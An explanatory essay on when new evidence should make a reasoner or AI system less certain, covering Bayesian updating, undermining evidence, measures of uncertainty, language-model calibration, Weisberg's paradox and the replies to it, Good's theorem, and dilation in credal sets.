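# When new evidence should make an AI system less certain

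## What it means for a system to become less certain

New evidence usually makes a reasoner more certain, but some evidence should make it less certain. Probability theory covers both cases, and researchers use it as a standard when testing how AI systems respond to evidence.

Suppose a patient has worrying symptoms and a positive blood test, so the doctor is fairly sure of the diagnosis. The laboratory then calls to say that it mixed up some samples and the result belongs to someone else. The call takes away the doctor's reason for being fairly sure, but it isn't evidence that the patient is healthy. The doctor should therefore return to the level of confidence that the symptoms alone supported.

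### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It starts from a prior probability, the degree of belief before the evidence arrives, and yields a posterior probability, the degree of belief afterwards. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with these symptoms have the disease. The test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Out of 100 patients, then, 36 sick ones and 6 healthy ones test positive. A positive result means 36 chances in 42 of disease, or 86%. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

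P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

The prior odds of disease are 40 to 60, and a positive result is nine times as probable with the disease as without it, so the posterior odds are 360 to 60, or 6 to 1. A negative result from a second, independent test of the same quality would divide the odds by nine and return the doctor to 40%. The laboratory's phone call also returns the doctor to 40%. Contrary evidence and the loss of old evidence can therefore lead to the same probability, and we can't tell from the probability alone which occurred.

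It may seem that the doctor cannot take the test result back after the call, because Bayes' rule treats evidence as certain once a reasoner has learned it, and no later evidence can move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. One answer is to describe the evidence more carefully. The doctor learned that the laboratory *reported* a positive result, and that is still true after the call. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that is itself in doubt. The reasoner works out the posterior for each possible result, then averages them, weighted by how probable each result now seems. After the call, the doctor thinks it 42% probable that the patient's own blood would test positive. A positive result would mean an 86% chance of disease and a negative one 7%, so the weighted average is 40%. Both approaches also handle partial doubt. If the laboratory had swapped half the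 samples at random and could not tell which, the doctor's estimate should be 63%, midway between 86% and 40%.

### Measures of uncertainty, and how they disagree

"Less certain" has several exact meanings. The most common measure is entropy, which tells how spread out a probability distribution is. It multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

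H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a yes/no question, entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. The doctor's entropy was 0.97 bits before the test, 0.59 after the positive result and 0.97 again after the call.

For quantities such as a temperature or a number of days, statisticians often measure uncertainty by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by the width of an interval that contains the true value with some set probability. A reasoner who cannot settle on one probability can give a range of probabilities, and the width of that range is a different measure of uncertainty. For example, a doctor using a new test whose accuracy nobody has measured might say only that the chance of disease lies between 30% and 60%. Theorists represent such a belief by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that gives each event a lowest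 and a highest probability. Another measure is confidence, the probability that a system assigns to its own answer.

When a yes/no question has a single probability, entropy, variance and confidence in the likelier answer change together because they all depend only on the distance from 50%. But it is easy to confuse doubt about a belief with uncertainty about the question. Suppose the laboratory never calls, and two more tests come back negative. The first lowers the doctor's probability from 86% to 40% and raises entropy from 0.59 to 0.97 bits. The second lowers the probability to 7% and entropy to 0.36 bits, so the doctor has changed their mind and is more certain than after the original positive result. An experiment that records only a drop in confidence in the old answer can't show whether someone has become less certain or changed their mind.

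With more than two possibilities, confidence in the leading answer and entropy can rise together, so that uncertainty falls by one measure and rises by the other. Suppose the doctor gives two common diseases 45% each and ten rare ones 1% each. A scan rules out one of the common diseases, and its findings are 4.5 times as probable under each rare disease as under the remaining common one. The remaining common disease is now at 50% and each rare one at 5%. Confidence in the leading diagnosis has risen from 45% to 50%, but entropy has also risen, from 1.7 to 2.7 bits, because half of the probability is now spread over ten diseases.

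Variance and entropy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a patient may need any whole number of days from one to nine to recover, each equally likely. A test then shows that the infection is either a very mild strain that lasts one day or a severe one that lasts nine, with equal chances. Entropy falls from 3.2 bits to 1 because only two of the nine possibilities remain, but variance rises from 6.7 to 16 because both are far from the mean of five days. The interval that covers every possibility still runs from one day to nine.

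The width of a credal set is another separate measure of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair has a heads probability of exactly 50%, so its entropy is at the maximum of one bit but its width is zero. An event with a probability somewhere between 5% and 15% has a width of ten points, but its entropy is at most 0.61 bits. Which measure to use depends on the decision. A hospital planning its beds cares about variance, while a doctor choosing which diseases to test for next probably cares more about entropy.

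### Randomness and ignorance

A coin toss illustrates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the reasoner fully knew the process producing the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which process that is. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both give heads a 50% probability. After ten heads in a row, the first person stays at 50%, while the second moves to 92% if they initially considered every bias equally likely.

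Evidence can push epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in opposite directions. Suppose a gambler is 90% sure that a coin has two heads, and otherwise believes it is fair. The gambler's probability for heads on the next toss is 95%, which is 0.29 bits of entropy. About 0.10 bits are aleatoric, from the one-in-ten chance that the coin is fair and its toss has one bit of randomness. The other 0.19 are epistemic, from not knowing which coin it is. If the coin then lands tails, the gambler knows it is fair, and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero. But the next toss now has a full bit of aleatoric uncertainty, so total uncertainty about the toss has more than tripled.

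*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models express doubt, describes epistemic uncertainty in machine learning as a lack of knowledge about the best model, which more training data can usually correct. The survey also reports that practical methods for separating the two sources of uncertainty are often unreliable. If an experiment finds that only epistemic uncertainty rose, that finding therefore depends on the separation method as well as the model.

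### Reading a model's confidence

A neural network that classifies images produces a probability for each label, and testers usually treat the highest as its confidence. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probability of each answer's letter. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because an answer's probability is split among the many sentences that express it. Testers therefore often ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

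The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". This statement is more text that the model generates, shaped by how people write about uncertainty, so it may not match the probability the model computes. Words are especially imprecise. In studies of human speakers that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Numbers can also mislead, since people tend to round to multiples of five and a precise-looking figure can suggest knowledge that nobody has. When Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial language models, they found that the conversational setting and the subject strongly affected how the models expressed uncertainty. In some cases the hedges and intensifiers tracked correctness perfectly, and in others they were inversely related to it. A change in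 a model's wording after new evidence is therefore only weak evidence that its computed probabilities changed.

Researchers judge a model's confidence by its calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a calibrated model gives its answers 45% confidence, then 45 in 100 such answers are right. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in the commercial models. Calibration is measured over a group of answers, and the result depends heavily on which group is chosen. Of the patients whose samples the laboratory mixed up, 40% have the disease, so a doctor who stays 86% confident after the call is overconfident by 46 percentage points for these patients. If mix-ups are rare, this error barely affects the doctor's overall calibration. Similarly, a model can score well on an ordinary calibration test and still respond badly when it learns that evidence is invalid,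 which is a reason to measure its confidence before and after such news as well as on average.

Calibration alone does not make estimates useful. If 40% of a doctor's patients had a disease, a doctor who ignored every test and told each patient "40%" would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimates would not help distinguish the patients who had the disease from those who didn't.

### When uncertainty should rise

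Four situations call for greater uncertainty. Evidence against a firm belief moves its probability from near 0 or 1 toward the middle, as the first negative test did. Undermining evidence, like the laboratory's call, shows that an earlier reason for a belief was unreliable without showing that the belief is false. Surprising data under a wrong model, such as symptoms that fit no disease on the doctor's list, should cast doubt on the list itself. In dilation, the reasoner's range of probabilities for an event widens whichever result of an inquiry they observe.

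### Where a trained system can register doubt

A deployed language model does not retain a correction the way a doctor remembers the laboratory's call the next day, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. The weights are the numbers that turn input into output probabilities, and they change only when the developer trains the model further. Within a conversation, the model can become less certain only through the text it reads.

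OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's description of how its models should behave, defines a model's input as a list of messages from the developer, the user, the model itself, and tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When a tool returns a result, the application adds it to the list and runs the model again. A failed test or a retracted article in the list can lower the model's confidence, and so can a doubt the model wrote down in its earlier reasoning. The effect lasts only while that text remains in the input. According to OpenAI, when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the system shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know. If a correction is removed, the model's later answers cannot take account of it. A new conversation starts from the same weights as the last one, with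 no trace of the correction unless the application has saved a note and adds it to the input.

An image classifier that processes one picture at a time has no such memory. Its output for one picture does not depend on earlier pictures, so it can be less certain about one picture than about another, but it cannot become less certain in the doctor's sense. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes for a course at the University of Groningen, gives a small example with a model that predicts numbers. The training data follow a sine curve between −π and π, and the model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each input. Outside that range its predictions go wrong, but the standard deviation grows, which gives the user a warning sign. Valdenegro-Toro points out that this sign is meaningful only in comparison with the uncertainty inside the training range. Experiments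 on classifiers make the same comparison when they use out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published norms that bear on when a model should become less certain. Anthropic sets out its intentions for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which it also uses in training. The constitution says that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the honesty traits it asks for. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in the Spec mean being truthful about what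 the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". An August revision, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The closest rule to one about changing one's mind covers what should not count as a reason to do so. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume that they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. A calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, also has to lower that confidence when its evidence falls away. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

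## How evidence raises uncertainty when the model is right

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule can never expect an observation to increase entropy on average, but a particular result can increase it. For example, an engineer might be 95% sure that a part is sound and run a test that gives the right answer for 95% of sound parts and 95% of faulty ones. Of 10,000 such parts, 9,500 are sound and 500 are faulty. The test passes 9,025 of the sound parts and 25 of the faulty ones, and it fails 475 of each. A pass therefore raises the engineer's confidence that the part is sound to 99.7%, while a fail lowers it to 50%.

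The engineer starts with 0.29 bits of entropy. A pass lowers this to 0.03 bits, and a fail raises it to 1 bit. Since 9.5% of parts fail, the expected entropy after the test is 0.905 × 0.03 + 0.095 × 1, or about 0.12 bits.

### Why expected entropy cannot rise

The proof takes a few lines. Let X be the question and Y the observation. The prior is the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is:

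p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x | y)

The function f(p) = −p log₂ p curves downward everywhere, so its value at an average is at least as large as the average of its values. Applying this to each answer x and adding up gives

H(X) = Σ_x f(p(x)) ≥ Σ_y p(y) Σ_x f(p(x | y)) = Σ_y p(y) H(X | Y = y)

The right-hand side is the expected entropy after the observation. The two sides differ by the mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), which is zero only if X and Y are independent. For the engineer's test it is 0.17 bits. The proof limits only the average entropy across results, so a single failing result can more than triple the engineer's entropy.

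The engineer makes the 9.5% forecast before knowing anything about this particular part. If the part is faulty, the test fails it 95% of the time, so a good test normally makes someone who is confident and wrong less certain. It also makes some people who are right less certain, since half of the parts that fail are sound.

A more accurate test would leave the engineer with less doubt after a fail. If the test were right 99% of the time, a fail would lower the probability that the part is sound to 16%, with an entropy of 0.64 bits, because the engineer would mostly believe the opposite. If the test were right 80% of the time, a fail would lower the probability only to 83%, with an entropy of 0.67 bits. Entropy rises most when the evidence is about as strong as the belief it contradicts.

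Variance follows the same pattern. The variance of a quantity equals its expected variance after an observation plus the variance of the posterior mean, and since the second term cannot be negative, the first cannot exceed the variance at the start. But again a single result can go the other way. Say the engineer wants to know how often a new machine works, and initially considers every success rate equally likely. Statisticians describe such beliefs with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where each success adds one to a and each failure adds one to b. Its mean is a/(a + b) and its variance is

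ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))

The engineer starts at Beta(1, 1) and reaches Beta(9, 1) after eight successes, with a mean of 90% and a variance of 0.0082. One failure then changes the belief to Beta(9, 2), which lowers the mean to 82% and raises the variance to 0.0124. Another success would have lowered the variance to 0.0069. Before that trial, the engineer thought a success was nine times as likely as a failure, so the expected variance after it was 0.0074. After the failure, the machine has to work three times in a row to bring the variance back to 0.0082.

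In some models, new evidence cannot raise uncertainty. If a quantity and its measurement errors both follow normal distributions, and the reasoner knows how large the errors typically are, the posterior variance depends only on the number of measurements, so even a reading far from what the reasoner expected cannot raise it.

### Evidence about a source

Undermining evidence, such as the laboratory's call to the doctor, can also raise entropy. Suppose a witness to a car accident reports that the traffic light was red. The investigator had considered red and green equally likely and knows that such witnesses are right 90% of the time, so the probability of red rises from 50% to 90%. The investigator then learns that the witness never saw the light and guessed. The probability should return to 50%, and entropy should go back up from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

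To get this result from Bayes' rule, the investigator needs a model in which the witness may not have seen the light. If 80% of witnesses saw it and report it correctly, and the other 20% guess and are right half the time, then 90% are right overall. Out of 100 accidents, the cases divide as follows.

| | Light red, report "red" | Light red, report "green" | Light green, report "red" | Light green, report "green" |
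|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness saw the light | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Witness guessed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Fifty witnesses report red, and the light was red in 45 of those cases, or 90%. Ten of the fifty guessed, and the light was red in five of those ten cases, or 50%. Before a witness reports, learning that the witness will guess doesn't change the probability that the light was red, because the light was red for half of the guessing witnesses and green for the other half. The witness's reliability becomes relevant to the color only after the report.

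An investigator whose model contains only the light and the report, with a fixed accuracy of 90%, has no way to represent the news that the witness guessed. The closest the investigator can come is to treat the news as evidence that the light was green, nine times as probable if it was green as if it was red. This gives the right answer here, but only by luck. If the witness had reported green, the probability of red would have been 10%, and treating the news this way would lower it to about 1% when it should return to 50%.

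The theorem about expected entropy still applies. Before asking whether the witness saw the light, the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance of hearing that the witness guessed, which would leave 1 bit of entropy, and an 80% chance of hearing that the witness saw it, which would leave none. The expected entropy is 0.2 bits, less than half of the current 0.47. Checking a source reduces uncertainty on average, even though the only result that changes the investigator's mind about the light is the one that increases uncertainty.

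### Weisberg's argument

The investigator can undo the effect of the report because the report is a claim in the model. Jonathan Weisberg argued in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that the standard rules fail when a belief comes straight from experience. Suppose a person sees what looks like a red jellybean, which raises their probability that it is red from 10% to 90%, and then notices that the lamps give off red light. The probability should fall back to 10%, but Weisberg proved that it cannot fall at all if the person applied Bayes' rule or Jeffrey's rule to the claim that the jellybean is red.

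The proof relies on rigidity, which means that both rules change the probability of the evidence but leave every probability *conditional on* the evidence unchanged. Let R be "the jellybean is red" and L be "the lamps are red", and let p and q denote probabilities before and after the look.

1. Before the look, the lamps have no bearing on the jellybean's real color, so p(L | R) = p(L | not R) = p(L).
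2. By rigidity, q(L | R) and q(L | not R) keep these values, so they are still equal to each other.
3. L is therefore still independent of R after the look, which means that q(R | L) = q(R) = 90%.

Learning about the lamps changes nothing, even if the person learns about them before seeing the jellybean. If the order should not affect the final result, then by a theorem of the mathematician Carl Wagner, seeing the jellybean must multiply the odds by the same factor either way. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so even a person who already knew about the lamps would have to go from 10% to 90% on seeing the jellybean.

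The obvious way to avoid the problem is to condition on "the jellybean looks red to me" and treat the look like the witness's report. Weisberg replies that this claim can be undermined too, for example by a phone call from a neurology laboratory saying that the person is a poor judge of their own color experiences. The argument thus relies on holism, the view that any belief drawn from experience can be undermined. People who think that beliefs about how things look are immune can simply condition on those beliefs, and Weisberg grants that not everyone will accept holism in this strong form.

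Bayes' rule also makes the evidence permanently certain. *Bayesian defeat of certainties* (Rescorla, 2024) proposes removing such certainties with a second procedure for conditioning on propositions that had a probability of zero.

### Replies to Weisberg

Most of the replies accept the proof but reject the way Weisberg set up the example. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, points out that applying Jeffrey's rule only to "red" and "not red" means the experience had no other direct effect on the person's beliefs, including any belief about what caused the change. For all that person believes, the new confidence might have come from sight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so they have no reason to care about the lamps. Anyone who has even a hunch that vision was responsible has more beliefs to update, and the paradox does not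 arise.

A simple model can handle the jellybean case correctly. Suppose that only red jellybeans look red under ordinary lamps, that all jellybeans look red under red lamps, and that the person gives red lamps a prior probability of 1 in 81. A jellybean that looks red is then 90% likely to be red, as in Weisberg's example, but its look also raises the probability of red lamps from about 1% to 11%. When the person notices that the lamps are red, the probability that the jellybean is red returns to its prior value of 10%.

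Wagner (2011, *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*) and Lange (2024, *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*) also trace the problem to Weisberg's choice of possibilities when applying the rule. Wagner adds that rigidity clearly fails for that choice. Miller (2016, *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*) notes that Jeffrey himself regarded rigidity as a precondition for using the rule.

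Miller proposes letting experience set the probabilities of combinations of claims. Suppose a father is unsure whether his daughter's bike is green and whether a colleague has slipped him a drug that distorts color vision. Each of the four combinations starts at 25%. When the bike looks green, the two combinations with the drug stay at 25% each. Without the drug, the combination in which the bike is green rises to, say, 45%, and the one in which it isn't falls to 5%. The father now thinks the bike is 70% likely to be green, but only 50% likely if he took the drug. He then uses Jeffrey's rule to update his other beliefs.

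Weisberg had anticipated this move and objected that an update rule should itself explain how an experience and background beliefs about optics combine to support a conclusion. In Miller's version, someone has already combined them before the rule applies. The list of combinations would also have to cover every possible reason for distrusting one's eyes. Miller replies that no form of conditioning takes experiences as inputs. Something outside the rule always has to turn an experience into probabilities, so this is not a particular disadvantage of the proposal.

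In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow is more sympathetic to Weisberg and offers a new rule. It allows the evidence from an experience to depend on a condition. For example, if the lighting is normal, the evidence is that the cube is red, but under trick lighting there is no evidence. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the lighting is normal and considers red and green equally likely. The first version of Gallow's rule gives a 95% probability that the cube is red, and 50% given trick lighting. Ordinary conditioning on "the cube looks red" gives the same numbers if trick lighting is as likely to make a cube look red as green. Huber argues that Gallow's rule is Jeffrey's rule applied to a finer set of possibilities.

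Rigidity is still disputed. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that we should give it up whenever learning that something is true also changes our view of how it is true. For example, two people each toss a coin, and we learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign from behind a curtain tells us this, the chance that both did is one in three. If we see one of the coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, the chance is one in two. Yablo accepts that a Bayesian can get both answers by also modeling how the news arrived, but considers this an unrealistic account of how people revise their beliefs.

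Weisberg's proof identifies a real error. A system that stores only its current probability for each claim, and not where that probability came from, cannot respond correctly when a source turns out to be bad. The replies show that a model that includes the source avoids this error, but the model must then include each way the source might fail.

### When more data raises epistemic uncertainty

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. The usual measure, however, makes no mention of future data. Let Y be the answer to a question, D the data so far, and J the unknown process that produces the data. Researchers split the entropy of Y into two terms:

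H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if J were known, and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure contradict each other.

The proof uses an example with two regions, which we can picture as machines that print a 0 or a 1. The first prints digits at random. The second always prints the same digit, but nobody knows which, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. All of the training data come from the first machine, and the task is to predict what the second will print. Someone who knew the second machine's digit would have no uncertainty, so by the usual measure the entire bit of uncertainty is epistemic. But more printouts from the first machine can't reduce it, so by the definition none of it is epistemic. It can't be aleatoric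 either, because a single printout from the second machine removes it.

Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data a person can collect. More of the same data reduces some epistemic uncertainty, but some shrinks only with data from elsewhere. Young argues that the natural objection, that researchers only ever meant "reducible by some data", concedes the point. Young adds that common practice assumes more of the same data will be enough, for instance when a system reacts to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. Calibration tests do not reveal the problem, because a model that gives each digit 50% is perfectly calibrated over many such machines.

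The contradiction is exact only when the training data contain nothing from the second machine, but including a very small share of its output hardly helps. If the second machine prints its usual digit 90% of the time and one training example in 10,000 comes from it, at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples, by a bound that Young derives.

Additional data can even increase the epistemic term on average. Young derives an exact formula for the effect of a new observation Z. Leaving out D, which conditions every term, it reads

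I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The left side is the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty. The right side is the information Z gives about the process J, minus the information Z would give about J to someone who already knew the answer Y. The formula follows from writing the information that Y and Z jointly give about J in two ways, with Y first or with Z first. If Z alone reveals nothing about J but would reveal something when combined with Y, the right side is negative and epistemic uncertainty rises on average.

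Young's simplest case uses the logical operation XOR, which indicates whether two bits differ. For each of two envelopes, a dealer flips a coin to decide whether to seal a red or a black card inside. We want to predict the second card's color, and the first card corresponds to J. At the start, knowing the first card would not help, so the full bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. The dealer then announces whether the cards match. The second card is still equally likely to be red or black, but anyone who knew the first card could now work it out. The full bit has therefore become epistemic, while total uncertainty remains 1 bit.

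Young's result is consistent with the theorem about expected entropy because the theorem applies to total uncertainty, which cannot rise on average. If the epistemic term is expected to rise, the aleatoric term must be expected to fall by at least as much. A higher epistemic term therefore does not by itself show that a system has become less certain of its answer.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) shows that new data cannot increase the epistemic term on average if the observations are independent of one another once the process is known, although a particular observation still can. The two machines satisfy this condition, and more printouts from the first machine leave the term unchanged. The envelope example doesn't satisfy it, because the announcement depends on both cards.

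The condition also fails in a more realistic example, in which Young uses a Gaussian process, a model of unknown curves whose values at nearby points are similar. The data lie between −3 and 3, and the task is to predict the curve's height at 4. Two hypotheses agree about the curve inside that range but disagree about how large its swings are outside it, so no amount of data from that range can distinguish them. But more data show where the curve is heading as it leaves the range, so each hypothesis gives a sharper prediction and the two predictions overlap less. Averaged over 20,000 simulated datasets, the epistemic term rose by a quarter between 2 and 32 data points, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With another pair of hypotheses, which the data could eventually distinguish, the term rose up to about 12 data points and then fell.

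### The value of free evidence

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that a person who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to do better if some possible result would change the choice. This holds even when the evidence may leave the person less certain, so that possibility is not a reason to avoid free evidence before an important decision.

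The proof resembles the one for entropy. Let U(a | y) be the expected utility of action a after result y. Someone who chooses before the observation has to pick one action for every result, while someone who waits can pick the best action for each:

max_a Σ_y p(y) U(a | y) ≤ Σ_y p(y) max_a U(a | y)

The person who waits could always ignore the result and act as planned, so waiting cannot lower the expected utility. The entropy theorem is a special case of Good's theorem. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Their best expected reward is then the negative of the entropy, and by Good's theorem free evidence cannot lower it on average.

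Suppose the engineer who is 95% sure that a part is sound earns $1,000 by using a sound part, loses $9,000 by using a faulty one, and earns nothing by discarding a part. Without the test, the engineer uses every part and expects to earn $500 on each. With the test, the engineer discards the parts that fail and expects to earn an average of $880 per part. The $380 gain comes entirely from the 9.5% of cases in which a failed test lowers the engineer's confidence to 50%, because using those parts would lose an average of $4,000 each. A pass doesn't change what the engineer does. If a faulty part cost only $500, the engineer would use even the parts that fail, so the test would be worth nothing.

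Good's theorem depends on several assumptions. Gathering the evidence must take no money or time. Observing it must not change the payoffs, as a medical test would if the patient had to report the result to an insurer. The person must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Finally, the guarantee covers only the payoff expected under the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the engineer's test passed and failed parts at random, an engineer who trusted it would discard half of the parts for no reason, and average earnings would fall from $500 to $250.

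Finally, the theorem assumes that the person has a single probability for each event. Someone whose beliefs form a credal set (a set of probability distributions) may find that every possible result widens the range of probabilities, and under some decision rules would even pay to avoid free evidence.

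## Dilation, when every possible result widens the range

A reasoner may use a credal set when the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, give the example of a poll before a two-candidate election. If 40% of voters have pledged to vote for Smith and 45% for the opponent, Smith's support lies between 40% and 55%, because the remaining 15% are undecided. A range can also arise when a reasoner knows the probability of each of two events but not how the events are related. If each has a probability of 50%, the probability that both happen could be anything from 0 to 50%.

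*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes two views of what such a set means. On one view, a rational person would ideally have a single probability, and the range only shows that nobody has worked it out yet. On the other, the range completely describes what the person believes, so further questioning would not narrow it.

To update a credal set, the reasoner usually applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The lowest and highest answers then form the new range. For an event A and a result B,

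lowest P(A | B) = min P(A and B) / P(B)

highest P(A | B) = max P(A and B) / P(B)

where the minimum and maximum run over every member of the set. Statisticians call this the generalized Bayes rule. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease between 30% and 60% and orders a test that is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. A positive result moves the range to 79–93% and a negative one moves it to 5–14%. Either way the range is less than half as wide as before. Dilation is the opposite case, in which every possible result makes the range wider.

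### The coin example

The greatest boxer and the greatest wrestler are about to fight, and nobody knows who is more likely to win. Someone tosses a fair coin to predict the winner, with heads for the boxer and tails for the wrestler. The coin has no influence on the fight. How likely is the prediction to be correct? *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) discusses a version of this puzzle, taken from the statistician Andrew Gelman.

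Let p be the probability that the boxer wins. Before the toss,

P(correct) = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

The prediction has exactly a 50% chance of being correct whatever p is, because a fair coin picks the winner half the time even if the fight is one-sided. If the coin lands heads, the prediction is correct only if the boxer wins, so its chance of being correct becomes p, and if the coin lands tails, it becomes 1 − p. A reasoner who allows p to be anything from 0 to 1 therefore goes from exactly 50% to a range of 0–100%, whichever way the coin lands.

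The same thing happens, less dramatically, if the reasoner knows that the fighters are fairly evenly matched.

| Probability that the boxer wins | Prediction correct, before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 50% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 30–70% | 50% | 30–70% | 30–70% |
| 60–90% | 50% | 60–90% | 10–40% |

Each member of the set updates normally. The member with p = 0.3 assigns a correct prediction a probability of 30% after heads and 70% after tails, which average to the original 50%. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 in both cases, so the toss is informative by that member's own measure. The member with p = 0.7 moves to 70% after heads and 30% after tails. The range widens because the members started at the same probability and the toss moves them in different directions. Dilation cannot happen to a reasoner with only one probability, because a result that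 raises the probability must be balanced by another that lowers it.

Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial with the same structure. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive different treatments, assigned by a random draw. Before the draw, each has a 50% chance of improving more than the other, by symmetry. After the draw, Oreta's chance depends on which treatment works better. If nobody knows which does, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

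### When dilation occurs

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) published the first systematic study of dilation, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. They consider a partition, which is a list of results where exactly one must occur, such as heads and tails. Dilation occurs when, for every result on the list, the event's probability range after learning that result strictly contains its range before.

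The table's last row shows why the definition requires the new range to contain the old one. With p between 60% and 90%, either result widens the range from a single value to 30 percentage points. But the reasoner also learns that the prediction is probably right (after heads) or probably wrong (after tails), so the toss is useful in the ordinary way.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's conditions for dilation concern the dependence between the event and the result. A simple measure of dependence is the ratio

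S = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

which is above 1 if B makes A more probable, below 1 if B makes A less probable, and exactly 1 if the two are independent. For a correct prediction and heads, S is 2p. For a correct prediction and tails, it is 2(1 − p).

When a partition dilates an event, two things must hold for each result. Any member of the set that gives the event its lowest probability after that result must have S below 1, and any member that gives it the highest must have S above 1. If the set also includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members, some member must have S equal to 1. In the coin example, that member has p = 0.5, which the 60–90% range excludes, so that row shows no dilation. Dilation requires these conditions, but they do not guarantee it.

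A different condition does guarantee dilation. For each result, at least one of the members that start with the lowest probability for the event must have S below 1, and at least one of those that start with the highest must have S above 1. In the coin example, every member starts at 50%, so they all count as both lowest and highest, and p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 together meet the condition for both heads and tails.

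Roughly, dilation requires the set of distributions to leave open whether a result makes the event more or less likely. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that, for sets built from two distributions that depart from independence by equal amounts in opposite directions, dilation occurs when the doubt about dependence is large relative to the doubt about the event itself. The coin example is an extreme case because there is no initial doubt about the event's probability.

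Finding one condition that is both necessary and sufficient for all credal sets has been harder. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed one, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) found cases where it fails, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. Pedersen and Wheeler later proved a characterization in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, where they thank Nielsen and Stewart for their example. The dispute does not affect Seidenfeld and Wasserman's original conditions or the coin example.

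### How much the range widens, and for how long

In *Divisive Conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measure how much dilation occurs and study when it persists as the reasoner considers fewer variables. Their measure is the smallest increase in the range's width across the possible results, which is 100 percentage points in the first row of the table and 40 in the second. Pedersen and Wheeler object that this measure can be positive without dilation. The last row is an example, with a value of 30 points.

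Herron and colleagues also show that dilation still appears in the limit of large samples in some robust Bayesian models, which repeat an analysis with many priors to see whether its conclusions hold. Collecting more data therefore does not always remove dilation.

In other models, a more detailed prior leaves less room for dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider an analyst who divides the possible success rates of a process into equal bands and gives each band the same probability, but leaves open how that probability is spread within the band. With ten bands and a single trial, their conditions imply that only the two middle bands dilate. The probability of the 40% to 50% band starts at exactly 10%, then widens to 7–11% after a success or 9–13% after a failure. With 100 bands, again only the middle two dilate, and they cover 2% of the scale instead of 20%.

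Further evidence can also undo dilation. Suppose the reasoner puts the boxer's chances at 30–70%, sees heads, and then hears from a reporter who is right 90% of the time that the boxer won. The probability that the prediction was correct rises to 79–95%, a range less than half as wide as before the report. But a reasoner who started with 0–100% stays there, because that range includes 0% and 100%, which no report can change. Gong and Meng prove that a reasoner using the generalized Bayes rule cannot learn anything without prior information, however strong the data.

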